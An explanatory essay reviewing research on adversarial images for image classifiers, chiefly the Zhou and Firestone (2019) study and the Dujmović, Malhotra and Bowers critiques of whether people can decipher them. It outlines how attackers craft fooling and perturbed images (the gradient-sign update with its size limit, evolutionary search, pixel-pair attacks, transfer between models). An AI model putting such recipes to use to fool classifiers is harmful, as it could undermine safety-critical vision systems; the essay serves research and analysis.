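# Can adversarial attacks produce only images that people cannot decipher, or will human validation always be needed?

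## What is an adversarial image, and what does it mean for a person to decipher one?

An adversarial image is a picture deliberately made or altered so that an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, gives a wrong answer. Such images matter for security, since a car whose software misreads a stop sign may not stop. They also matter to psychologists, because a program that labels a patch of coloured static "armadillo" does not seem to work the way human vision does. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people looking at these images can often pick out the machine's answer, which researchers have mostly assumed they could not do. The significance of this finding depends on how attackers make the images and what experimenters ask people about them.

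### Classifiers and their lists of labels

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) defines a classifier as a function that maps an image's pixel values to one label from a fixed list. Research in this area often uses the labels from two image collections, MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST contains handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel greyscale and has ten labels, 0 to 9. ImageNet contains photographs and has 1,000 labels, including "bagel", "robin" and "volcano".

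These classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using labelled examples. The network computes a score for each label, and the scores add up to 100%. The label with the highest score is the network's answer, and researchers call that score its confidence.

A classifier's list of labels usually has no entry for "none of these", so a network whose only labels are digits will return a digit for a photograph of a shoe. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. Zhou and Firestone point out that a classifier cannot make this distinction, because it has to return whichever label fits best.

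### Perturbed images and fooling images

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note that the literature has no consistent definition of an adversarial example. They define it broadly as any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. Much of the research uses a narrower definition, which covers only slightly changed versions of pictures that the model had classified correctly.

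Those small changes produce a *perturbed image*. In a famous example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The photograph still looks the same to a person, but the network GoogLeNet now labels it "gibbon" (the machine's label) instead of "panda" (the source label).

A *fooling image* shows no real object, so it has no source label. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presents a white image with red, stitch-like lines that a network confidently labelled "baseball", and squares of static that it identified as animals with equal confidence.

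### How attackers make a perturbed image

The recipe borrows the machinery of training. During training, a computer measures how wrong the network's answer is with a number called the loss, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little (this is the gradient), and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and moves the pixels instead. To push a picture x towards a chosen wrong label t, the attacker repeats four steps:

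1. Compute the loss L for the label t, which is high when the network gives t a low score.
2. Work out for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would reduce that loss.
3. Shift every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that reduces it.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than a fixed amount ε from the original.

In symbols, each round replaces the current picture x′ with

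x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′, t))

and then enforces the size limit

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

where i runs over all the pixel values. No single value may end up further than ε from where it began. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes the same limit as ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of full size ε. Their panda attack was *untargeted*, meaning that it pushed the picture away from "panda" without aiming at "gibbon". A *targeted* attack aims at a particular label. The single step is quick, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was not designed to find the smallest change that works. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that projected gradient descent, which repeats the step, is about the strongest attack that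 gradients alone allow. It remains in use, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the same procedure with the same limit. That paper warns that accurately measuring a model's resistance may take thousands of rounds.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such faint changes to the way they add up across many pixel values. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, shifting every value by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by ε × m × n. This change grows with n even though ε stays the same. A 256-by-256 colour picture has 196,608 values and an MNIST digit has 784, so with the same ε and m, the picture's sum changes about 250 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly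 enough for the same reasoning to apply.

The procedure accounts for human perception only by proxy, through ε, which limits how much each pixel can change but doesn't consider what the changed pixels might look like to a person. Mądry and colleagues want the set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity", and they leave fuller notions of similarity to future research. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), a larger ε fools the model more often and is easier for people to notice.

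### How Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues generated images without starting from a photograph. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best candidates, varies them at random and repeats. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each label. In each round it picks a stored image, mutates it and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored one for every label on which it scores higher. This method needs only the network's scores, not its gradients.

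The images depend heavily on how the algorithm represents them. Under *direct encoding*, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently, so the images still look like television static. Under *indirect encoding*, the algorithm stores a small network of formulas that computes each pixel's colour from its position, so a mutation to one formula changes many pixels at once. A bell curve applied to the horizontal position makes the image symmetrical from left to right, and a sine wave applied to the vertical position makes it repeat from top to bottom. The results are regular patterns of stripes, grids and blobs.

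Within 50 generations, both encodings produced images that LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, classified with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which handles the 1,000 ImageNet labels, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence in the static images was 21.59%, although images for 45 labels reached 99% or more. Its median confidence in the regular patterns reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations.

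Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images without evolution, by following the gradient from a nearly blank picture. Goodfellow and colleagues used a faster method, taking one gradient step from random noise towards a chosen label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, this step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average. They concluded that the rich geometry of the evolved patterns comes from the search procedure and that images without such geometry can also fool a network.

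Nguyen and colleagues call their images "unrecognizable" in their paper's title, based on their own judgement from looking at them. They had hoped for recognisable images, which was reasonable because visitors to a website had already bred some with the same indirect encoding by choosing the pictures they liked. They also qualify the word. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "remote control" has a grid of buttons, and for many images a viewer who is told the label can begin to see where it came from.

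### A 4 that the machine reads as a 9

"Humans cannot classify it" can mean that people cannot tell what label the machine gives the image, or that they no longer see the source label. An attacker who perturbs a picture wants people to miss the machine's label but still see the source label.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, altered MNIST digits by setting pixels to full intensity, two at a time, each time choosing the pair that did most to raise the target label's score and lower the others. On average, a successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels. They got LeNet to classify each digit as every other digit, 90 combinations in all, and 9 was one of the easier targets.

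An image of a 4 can be altered so that LeNet classifies it as a 9. Researchers could then ask some people which digit they see, and ask others which digit they think LeNet assigned.

| Digit that people see | Can people guess that the machine answered 9? | Result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | Full success |
| 4 | Yes | The machine is wrong, but the image is decipherable |
| 9 | Does not matter | Failure: the picture has become a 9 and the machine read it correctly |
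| Neither, or no digit | Does not matter | Unclear: the picture may have no right answer |

An attack can easily turn a handwritten 4 into a real 9 by accident, since a 4 with an open top needs only a short stroke across the gap. An attacker who only counts changed answers will record this as a success, and a test that includes such images will score the model's correct answer, 9, as an error.

Papernot and colleagues tested their altered digits on people, but asked only about the source label. In one experiment, 184 online participants looked at 1,707 altered digits and reported whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. They named the source digit 90% of the time when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels and 71% of the time above that threshold, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits. Papernot and colleagues took this to mean that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation",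 which does not follow, because people can notice speckles all over a 4 and still call it a 4. Participants were not asked to guess the machine's label for each digit, but Zhou and Firestone later asked people to do so for 100 of these images.

A fooling image has no source label to preserve, and the right answer is "nothing". Goodfellow and colleagues use the term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would put in none of the available categories. The attacker therefore wants people to see no object or, if they have to choose a label, to reject the machine's.

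### Forced choice, foils and chance

Few people would look at a golden blob and say "bagel" unprompted, so experimenters use a *forced choice*, in which a person sees the image and must pick from a set of options that includes the machine's label. The other options are called *foils*. Zhou and Firestone told most of their participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess that name. *Agreement* is the share of trials on which a person picks the machine's label.

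Someone who chooses blindly among k options will agree with the machine on an average of 1 trial in k. This rate is the *chance level*, which is 50% with two options, 12.5% with eight, 11.1% with nine and 2.1% with 48. Agreement of 10% would be far below chance with two options but nearly five times chance with 48.

An image is *decipherable* if people choosing from a stated set of options pick the machine's label more often than chance, and *undecipherable* if they do not. *Rejected images* are undecipherable images for which people pick the machine's label less often than chance. In that case people have seen something that points them to another answer, whereas people who pick the label at chance may have seen nothing that helps them choose.

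The foils in the "stated set of options" can make the task easy or hard. A person can choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob by colour alone, but colour does not help if the foil is "pretzel". An altered digit has only nine possible foils, so the choice of options is mostly settled. An ImageNet picture has 999, and somebody has to decide which of them to show.

The number of people tested also matters, because an image can seem undecipherable when too few people have looked at it. Suppose 12 out of 20 people prefer the machine's label to a single foil. Blind guessing would produce a result at least that good about one time in four, so this result doesn't establish that people can decipher the image. If 120 out of 200 people prefer the label, also 60%, guessing would do at least as well only about three times in a thousand.

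Researchers can measure agreement with the machine either by counting the people who score above chance or by averaging over trials. A person who picks blindly from 48 labels for each of 48 images matches the machine on one image on average, so two matches is already above chance, though blind guessing produces two or more about a quarter of the time. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that counting people above chance treats someone who agrees with the machine on 2 images the same as someone who agrees on all 48. They prefer the average agreement. The count shows whether people agree with the machine at all and the average shows how much, so the count can be very high while the average is low.

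Deciphering an image demands less than recognising it. Zhou and Firestone grant that people probably could not name the machine's label for most of these images without some idea of the options, but they point out that the machine also picks from a list.

### Transfer

An adversarial image *transfers* when it was made against one model but also fools another. Transfer matters in practice because an attacker often cannot inspect the target model and has to build the image on a different one. Szegedy and colleagues made altered images of digits against each of six models and tested them on the other five. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair.

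Testing whether a second model gives an image the same wrong label as the first is stricter than testing whether it gives any wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues applied the stricter test to their regular patterns. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet on 17.3% of the images evolved against AlexNet. With 1,000 labels, random guessing would match about 0.1% of the time. Networks that differ in design evidently pick up on some of the same features, though most of the patterns are specific to the network they were evolved against. A person given a forced choice is in roughly the same position as the second network, but with far fewer labels to choose from.

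Zhou and Firestone left open, for future work, whether anyone can refine an attack until it produces only images that people cannot decipher. If every attack keeps producing both decipherable and undecipherable images, someone will always have to show them to people to find the undecipherable ones.

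## Can people decipher images made only to fool a machine?

Zhou and Firestone raised that question after running eight experiments with images that other researchers had made only to fool a network. The regular patterns and the static came from Nguyen and colleagues, and the altered digits came from Papernot and colleagues. The two newer sets were photographs with a patch of noise in one corner and computer renderings of 3D objects with altered surfaces.

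Zhou and Firestone recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each experiment had a new group of 200 people, except the last, which had 400. In all but one experiment, the instructions described a machine that sometimes "gives surprising answers", and people had to guess its answer. Zhou and Firestone dropped anyone who quit early or whose median response took less than a second, since those people were probably just clicking through. That left between 161 and 195 people in each group of 200, and 368 of the 400. The results held up when they included the dropped people.

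### Two labels

The first experiment used 48 of the regular patterns that had fooled AlexNet. Each person saw every pattern once, with the machine's label and one drawn at random from the other 47 patterns' labels under it. People picked the machine's label on 74% of trials, where chance would give 50%. Of the 185 people, 98% picked the machine's label more often than not, and most people picked it for 45 of the 48 patterns.

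A random foil can be very easy to reject, though, as with the golden blob, where colour alone favours "bagel" over "pinwheel". To address this, Zhou and Firestone ran a second experiment in which the foil was AlexNet's own second choice, which for the golden blob was "pretzel". Of the 181 people tested, 91% still picked the first choice more often than not, but the share of patterns for which most people picked it fell from 94% to 71%. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people pick up on "deeper features" than colour, and that the machine's second choice also made some sense to people, since they rejected it less often than a random label.

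Dujmović and colleagues think the machine's second choice was the wrong alternative to offer people. AlexNet usually gave its first choice over 99% confidence, which left less than 1% for all other labels combined, so the label it ranked second need not be the one that would tempt a person most. This seems right, and it means the second experiment shows only that people can often tell the machine's first choice from its second, not that they could tell it from whatever else the picture looks like to them.

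### All 48 labels at once

Choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet labels would be impractical for people, so Zhou and Firestone showed them all 48 labels at once and let them use any label as often as they liked. Random guessing would now match the machine's label about once in 48 tries. Of the 161 people, 88% beat that rate, and people as a group beat it on 79% of the patterns. The machine's label was among the five that people chose most often for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10.4% expected by chance.

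Another group of 174 people saw the same patterns and the same 48 labels but heard nothing about a machine. They were asked only "What is this?" Agreement with the machine barely changed, and was above chance for 90% of people and 81% of patterns. Zhou and Firestone took this to mean that the agreement doesn't depend on the odd instruction to think like a machine.

In *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blogger who went through the raw data suggests that the two groups' answers may have matched because people named what they saw in both tasks, without working out what a machine would do. This fits a finding from earlier work by Folke, Li and colleagues, reported in their *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), that people tend to assume an AI reaches its decisions the way they do. People pick the machine's label whether they are predicting the machine or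 naming what they see, so the explanation doesn't affect whether an image is decipherable. It does affect whether the results are evidence that people have a special knack for predicting machines.

Researchers have since studied prediction more directly, using ordinary, unaltered photographs that networks get wrong. Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, ran five experiments on whether untrained people can predict when and how these errors happen. Folke and colleagues found that people caught more of the AI's errors when they saw explanations in the form of example images or saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to the model's answer.

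### Static, digits, corner noise and 3D objects

For the static, Zhou and Firestone reversed the task. All eight images stayed on the screen, and on each trial a label such as "robin" appeared beside five photographs of robins. People had to choose the square of static that matched best. They did better than chance, which was 12.5%, on all eight images. For six of the eight, the label people matched to the image most often was the one the machine had given it. Zhou and Firestone point out that, on a very close look, many of the squares have a small object near the middle.

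People also got better as they went along. Zhou and Firestone attributed this to practice and suggested that training might help people decipher such images. According to *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, people could also have been ruling out squares they had already used, since the same eight were always in view. Both explanations could be true, but ruling out squares can't explain the whole result. The line the blogger fitted to the scores starts at about 23%, nearly twice the chance level, before there were any squares to rule out. A person with no idea what the squares showed would average one match in eight, even if they never chose the same square twice.

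The digit experiment used 100 of the altered digits that had fooled LeNet. People saw each altered digit above a row of clean ones and had to say which digit LeNet had mistaken it for. The true digit was not an option, which left nine choices and a chance level of 11.1%. People picked LeNet's answer more often than chance on 73% of the digits.

This result looks weaker in the raw data. The blogger noticed that people answered "8" far more than any other digit, and concluded that they "just classified everything as an 8". They perhaps favoured 8 because the attack lights up extra pixels, which can close an open loop. But this bias can't fully explain the result. Someone who always answers "8" matches the machine only on digits that the machine also read as 8, which wouldn't put people above chance on 73 digits out of 100. People seem to have had a strong bias towards 8 and a weak tendency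 to agree with the machine.

The corner-noise images came from an attack called LaVAN, which can disturb as little as 2% of a photograph's pixels, near the border and away from the main object. It made the network Inception V3 label a daisy a jaguar and a subway train a milk can. Zhou and Firestone showed 195 people 22 of these photographs, each with two labels and five example photographs per label. People preferred the machine's label on all 22. But LaVAN's creators had already noticed that the noise sometimes looks like a tiny version of the target, and the blogger thought that some patches looked exactly like it. In those cases the attack had more or less drawn a small picture of the target, which people recognized.

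The last experiment used 106 images built from ten familiar objects, including a turtle, a baseball and an orange. Each object had a surface texture that made Inception V3 misclassify it from several angles, so that an orange might be labeled a power drill. People saw three views of an object and two labels, again with example photographs, and preferred the machine's label for 78% of the objects. Some cases were easier than the orange, such as one the blogger picked out in which the machine labeled a dog "airedale", which is a breed of dog.

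Every image in the eight experiments had a change that people could see. Zhou and Firestone left out faint changes like the one in the panda photograph, so their results don't cover a large and popular family of attacks. They doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in that photograph, even with only two labels to choose from. They argue that faint changes are a poor test of how people recognise objects, and they offer a conjecture, "knowable noise", about when visible changes should be decipherable. All the images were made against AlexNet, LeNet or Inception V3, and the results might differ for images made against newer models.

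### The three images that people rejected

In the first experiment, people rejected the machine's label for 3 of the 48 patterns, even though the only alternative was a random label. Zhou and Firestone write that such images "better meet the ideal of an adversarial example", because people disagree with the machine's label instead of just failing to see the object it names.

An attacker would want only images like these three, and so would a researcher who wants to show that machines and people see differently. But Zhou and Firestone report that it was "not clear in advance" which images people could decipher. They identified these three by showing all 48 images to people.

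This leads them to ask whether attackers can ever refine their methods "to produce only those images that humans cannot decipher", or whether attacks will always produce a mix of images that people can and cannot decipher. If it is always a mix, they write, "it may well be that human validation will always be required" to find the truly adversarial ones. They also suggest that developers routinely test candidate images on people when checking any new classifier.

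There is little evidence for this. Zhou and Firestone didn't test whether anyone could predict which patterns people would reject, so "not clear in advance" describes only their own experience. A careful observer or a program might have been able to predict this correctly.

The number three could also change if someone repeated the experiment. A pattern counted as rejected when fewer than half of the people chose the machine's label. With 185 people, chance alone typically moves that share by three or four percentage points, enough to change the result for a pattern near 50%.

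### Counting people or counting answers

Zhou and Firestone reported the average agreement only for their first experiment. For the others, they reported the share of people and the share of images that scored above chance. They explained that raw scores depend on factors such as attention and motivation, which are unrelated to what is in the images.

They also published their data, which Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) used in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* to show that people who chose from 48 labels matched the machine on fewer than 5 of the 48 patterns on average. A pattern could also count towards the 79% if only 5 out of 200 people matched the machine on it, although about 4 would do so by guessing.

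Dujmović and colleagues give averages for all eight experiments in their longer 2020 paper. The table compares these averages with the shares that Zhou and Firestone reported.

| Experiment | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, random foil | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's second choice as foil | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
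| Patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Corner noise | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

In the two 48-label experiments, none of the 335 people agreed with the machine on as many as half of the trials. With the digits, 89% of people beat chance, but the average person matched the machine on about 16 digits in 100, compared with 11 for someone guessing.

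To show how little it took for a person to count as agreeing, Dujmović and colleagues worked out what would happen if everyone wore a blindfold. A blindfolded person picks one of 48 labels at random, 48 times over. The chance of a match on any one trial is 1/48, and the chance of exactly k matches is

C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials are the matches. This gives three groups:

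1. No matches: (47/48)⁴⁸, or 36.4% of people.
2. Exactly one match: 48 × (1/48) × (47/48)⁴⁷, or 37.2%.
3. Two or more matches: everyone else, or 26.4%.

One match in 48 is exactly the chance level. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, and split the people with exactly one match down the middle, counting half of them. The blindfolded group would therefore score

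26.4% + ½ × 37.2% = 45%

The real group scored 88% (142 of 161 people). That is far above 45%, so the calculation doesn't overturn the original result.

Dujmović and colleagues also ranked the 48 labels by how often people chose them for each pattern. On average, the machine's label ranked ninth when people were guessing the machine's answer and tenth when they were asked "What is this?" It wasn't the most popular label for 75% of the patterns when people were guessing the machine's answer, or for 79% when they were asked what the pattern was. These results are compatible with Zhou and Firestone's finding that the machine's label made the top five for 63% of patterns (30 of 48). If it is in the top five for 30 patterns and still averages ninth, it must rank much lower for the other 18.

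The patterns differ a lot in how easy they are to interpret. The one that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence. The "computer keyboard" has rows of rectangles, which could also be several other things. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was too low to rule out chance. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people were mostly making educated guesses from features like colour and curvature, and ran five new experiments to test this.

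The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* also counted people, but only those whose own score was too high to be luck. In the first experiment, 81% of people met this standard, but only 31% did when the alternative label was the machine's second choice, 47% with 48 labels, 16% with the 3D objects, 15% with the digits and 8% with the static.

These numbers are weaker evidence against Zhou and Firestone than they appear. Each person had only eight trials with the static, and the blogger's standard required five matches to pass. Someone guessing would manage that about once in 800 tries, so although only 8% of people passed, that is far more than guessing would produce. The standard is too strict to tell us much about a person who answered only eight questions.

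### Firestone's review and the authors' answer

The journal eLife published the 2020 paper by Dujmović and colleagues along with its three reviews, one of them signed by Chaz Firestone. He reviewed an earlier, harsher draft, and some of what he objected to is no longer in the paper. The draft called the original analysis "statistically unsound", a phrase the authors removed after all three reviewers objected to language like this. They also deleted a passage in which agreement "drops" from 88% to 57.76% under a stricter test. Firestone had pointed out that only about 5% of guessers would pass the stricter test, so the two figures have different baselines and the lower one doesn't show a drop in agreement.

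Firestone compares the choice of measure to testing a claim that a diet is "totally" ineffective. You could work out how much weight the dieters lost on average, or count how many lost any weight at all. If 95% of them lost something, the diet isn't totally ineffective, even if nobody lost much. The average could also hide the fact that most people gained a little, if a few people lost a lot. Firestone considers both measures legitimate and notes that the results of the eight experiments are above chance on both.

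The published paper largely accepts this. It says the original measure is reasonable for testing whether agreement is above chance, but may be misleading about how much agreement there is.

Firestone also uses the blindfold calculation to argue the opposite. Readers would assume that a guessing group scores 50% on the original measure, so if it scores 45%, then 88% is further above chance than they thought. The authors answer that they were worried about a different mistake. A reader who sees that 98% of observers chose the machine's label "at above-chance rates" might wrongly think that 98 people out of 100 give an image the same label as the machine. Firestone's arithmetic is correct, but the wording does carry the risk of misreading that worried the authors.

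They disagree more seriously about what Zhou and Firestone had claimed. Firestone says the aim was to refute one statement by Nguyen and colleagues, that their images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". He quotes a message in which Nguyen agrees that the phrase "might have been an overstatement". By his account, he and Zhou concluded only that human intuition is a better guide to a machine's mistakes than people had thought.

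Dujmović and colleagues give two answers. First, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that it is *possible* to produce totally unrecognisable images, not that all of their images were unrecognisable, and they had noticed that some become recognisable once you know the label. Second, Zhou and Firestone claimed more than Firestone now does, writing of "surprisingly universal agreement" and saying that human and machine classification are "robustly related". Dujmović and colleagues say their own findings would be consistent with the modest claim if Zhou and Firestone had made only that one.

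Both answers are partly right. An average can't refute the claim that some unrecognisable images exist, and the three rejected patterns are, if anything, evidence for it. "Universal" fairly describes how many people beat chance, but not how often they agreed with the machine. However, Zhou and Firestone had toned down their language before publication. In their December 2018 manuscript, they called human intuition a "far more reliable guide" than people had imagined, and they dropped the "far" in the published version. They also changed the abstract, from saying that intuition "is thus" a surprisingly reliable guide to saying that it "may be" one.

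Firestone also objects that the critics concentrated on the 48-label task, which he and Zhou had designed to be as hard as possible. People often answered within a few seconds, which isn't long enough to read 48 labels, so low agreement was to be expected. The critics reply that they chose this task because its results were the most impressive and because it comes closest to what a network does. Whether its results are the most impressive depends on whether you compare ratios or differences. With 48 labels, people matched the machine on 4.9 patterns, nearly five times the 1 expected from guessing. With two labels, they matched it on 35.6 patterns, only about one and a half times the 24 expected from guessing, but the gain was almost 12 patterns instead of about 4.

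The published texts support Dujmović and colleagues on one point. Firestone says that he and Zhou had always thought people were making educated guesses from superficial features. But in their paper they raised superficial features as a worry, presented the second experiment as the answer to it, and concluded that people see "deeper features". They did say later in the paper that people and networks may both be "playing along" by picking the best label on offer, which is closer to what Firestone says in his review, but they didn't conclude this from the second experiment.

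### What both sides accept

Dujmović and colleagues accept that average agreement was above chance in all of the original experiments, and Firestone accepts that this is consistent with fairly low agreement overall. They still disagree about whether this is important for understanding how human vision works, but the open question about attacks doesn't depend on that.

Firestone also agrees with Dujmović and colleagues that the attack by Nguyen and colleagues produces both decipherable and undecipherable images. He sees this mix as what he and Zhou had predicted. He argues that the important question is whether the process that makes the images tends to produce only undecipherable ones or both kinds, and that a researcher who looks for undecipherable ones will find some. Dujmović and colleagues say that many adversarial images are clearly interpretable and that they never claimed all of them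 were undecipherable.

The share of patterns that people can't decipher is harder to determine, because it changes with the task and the strictness of the test, even for the same 48 patterns used in four of the experiments. In the table, the middle column counts every pattern that scored no higher than chance. The last column also includes patterns that scored higher, but not by enough to rule out luck. Its figures for the first three rows come from *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, which kept a slightly different set of participants. The figure for the fourth row comes from Dujmović and colleagues.

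| Task | Patterns no higher than chance | Patterns not clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 3 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Machine's first choice or its second | 14 of 48 | 22 of 48 |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's | 10 of 48 | 19 of 48 |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 9 of 48 | 21 of 48 |

So an attacker who used people to pick out the undecipherable patterns could end up with 3 or 22 of them from the same images. Some patterns in the last column may well be decipherable, and testing more people would settle those cases. It wouldn't remove the difference between the rows, which comes from the labels that people had to choose from. Anyone using human validation to sort adversarial images first has to decide which wrong labels to offer alongside the machine's.

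## Do standard attacks already produce only undecipherable images?

After reanalysing the 2019 data, Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments of their own. Most of their images came from the evolutionary algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues, which produced some pictures that people could decipher and some that they couldn't. Dujmović and colleagues also made new images of static with a standard gradient attack, and found no sign that people could decipher any of them.

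Each experiment had 200 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

### Foils that fit the picture

The first experiment tested how much the choice of foils matters. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the 48 patterns that Zhou and Firestone had used and presented each with four options. Half of the people saw foils that the researchers had picked by eye from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network called a volcano, they had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could plausibly contain such a curve. The other half saw the same ten patterns with three foils drawn at random from the 48 labels.

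When the other labels were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the chance level of 25%. When the other labels also fitted the picture, they chose it 28.5% of the time. That difference from chance is small but probably real, since guessing would produce one that large only about three times in a thousand.

The ten patterns weren't unusually hard. Dujmović and colleagues told reviewers that they drew the patterns at random and then checked for pictures that look like the thing named, such as the chainlink fence. In Zhou and Firestone's task with 48 labels, people had chosen the same label as the machine 7.87% of the time for these ten, compared with 9.96% for the full set, and the difference was not statistically significant.

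Firestone objected to how the researchers chose the foils. He argued that because the researchers are human, other people will naturally agree with them if they pick the labels that seem to fit a picture best. He added that he and Zhou never claimed that the machine's label would be people's first choice out of 1,000. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge this risk in choosing foils. They tried to limit it by avoiding foils too close in meaning, such as "acoustic guitar" for a picture labelled "electric guitar". They also accept that the experiment can't show whether agreement would be near chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels.

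Firestone is right that the result is unsurprising, but it is still informative. The network could also have chosen "lighter" or "table lamp", yet it gave "volcano" more than 99% confidence. People could see that the picture belonged with a handful of glowing things, but mostly couldn't narrow it down further. The same ten pictures were easy to decipher with one set of foils and barely decipherable with the other, so the result doesn't show that the algorithm makes undecipherable images.

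The fifth experiment used the same design with images that fool many networks at once. Nguyen had told Zhou and Firestone that, after reading their paper, he had a stronger sense that people can decipher such images "very well". He also supplied Dujmović and colleagues with 10,000 images from ten separate runs of his algorithm. They chose 20 to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. To guide their choice of foils, they asked 20 people to suggest three labels for each image.

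People did much better than chance with random foils, but slightly worse than chance with the competing foils. Any two networks agreed on a label more than 90% of the time, but this consensus made little difference to how often people agreed with them. People agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks.

Before choosing the 20 images, Dujmović looked through the candidates to exclude any that were simply pictures of the object named. This was human validation on a small scale. The researchers had already screened the images with ten networks, but they still wanted a person to check that the images were adversarial.

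### The best and worst of five

Nguyen and colleagues generated a set of five patterns for each label, and each of Zhou and Firestone's 48 patterns came from one of these sets. In their second experiment, Dujmović and colleagues tested what happens when a pattern is replaced with another from the same set.

In an earlier version of this experiment, in 2019, Dujmović and colleagues picked the patterns themselves, some with obvious features of the object named and others without. Reviewers of the longer paper asked for a less subjective method, so the researchers showed 100 people five patterns for each of ten labels and asked which looked most like the object and which looked least like it. A new group of 100 people then saw the ten "best" patterns, and another 100 saw the ten "worst". Both groups chose from four labels for each pattern, with the wrong labels picked at random.

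People who saw the best patterns chose the machine's label far more often than chance. People who saw the worst patterns chose it less often than chance, even though the alternatives were random. In their replies, Dujmović and colleagues give the example of "tile roof". One pattern with this label had 75% agreement in the first experiment, and a different one had about 17%, where chance was 25%.

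The same algorithm, aimed at the same label, produced some patterns that people could decipher and others that they rejected. The network's confidence was over 99% for both, so it didn't help tell them apart. One group of people had to sort the patterns, and new groups then confirmed the sorting.

Firestone considers this "perfect evidence" for the mix he and Zhou had predicted, and argues that selecting undecipherable images is different from generating them. Dujmović and colleagues reply that their question was whether people and networks share an idea of what a tile roof looks like. If they did, people should recognise every image that the network confidently classifies as a tile roof, but they don't.

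Both points are sound, but only Firestone's bears on whether attackers need human validation. An attacker who wants only undecipherable tile-roof images can't use an algorithm that also makes recognisable ones, unless someone removes those afterwards.

Firestone is less convincing when he says that the images he used were an "unbiased" selection. He and Zhou took them from Nguyen and colleagues' paper, and researchers don't usually choose a paper's images at random. The best and worst patterns aren't a random sample either. Firestone points out that their combined average is above chance, but we can infer little about the three patterns in between from the average of the two extremes. Nobody in this dispute tested a random sample of the algorithm's output on people, so we don't know what share of its patterns is decipherable. The 10,000 images that Nguyen supplied would have been a good source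 for such a sample.

### Averages can hide a mixture

In their third experiment, Dujmović and colleagues compared four kinds of fooling image from Nguyen and colleagues. The images were either regular patterns or static, and were evolved to fool either an ImageNet network or a digit classifier. People saw ten images of each kind and chose from ten labels for each image, so chance accuracy was 10%. The researchers excluded two people who answered too quickly.

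Agreement averaged about 26% on the images made to fool ImageNet networks. It was much lower on the images made to fool digit classifiers, at 13.53% for the patterns and 10.43% for the static. Agreement on the static was indistinguishable from chance, so generating static to fool a digit classifier might look like an attack that produces only undecipherable images.

An average of 10% doesn't guarantee this, though. If people never chose the machine's label for five images and chose it 20% of the time for the other five, the average would also be 10%, even though half of the images would be decipherable. The images in a similar test by Dujmović and colleagues in 2019, also with ten labels, varied widely:

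| Kind of fooling image | Lowest agreement on an image | Highest agreement on an image |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, ImageNet labels | 5.05% | 58.59% |
| Static, ImageNet labels | 2.52% | 53% |
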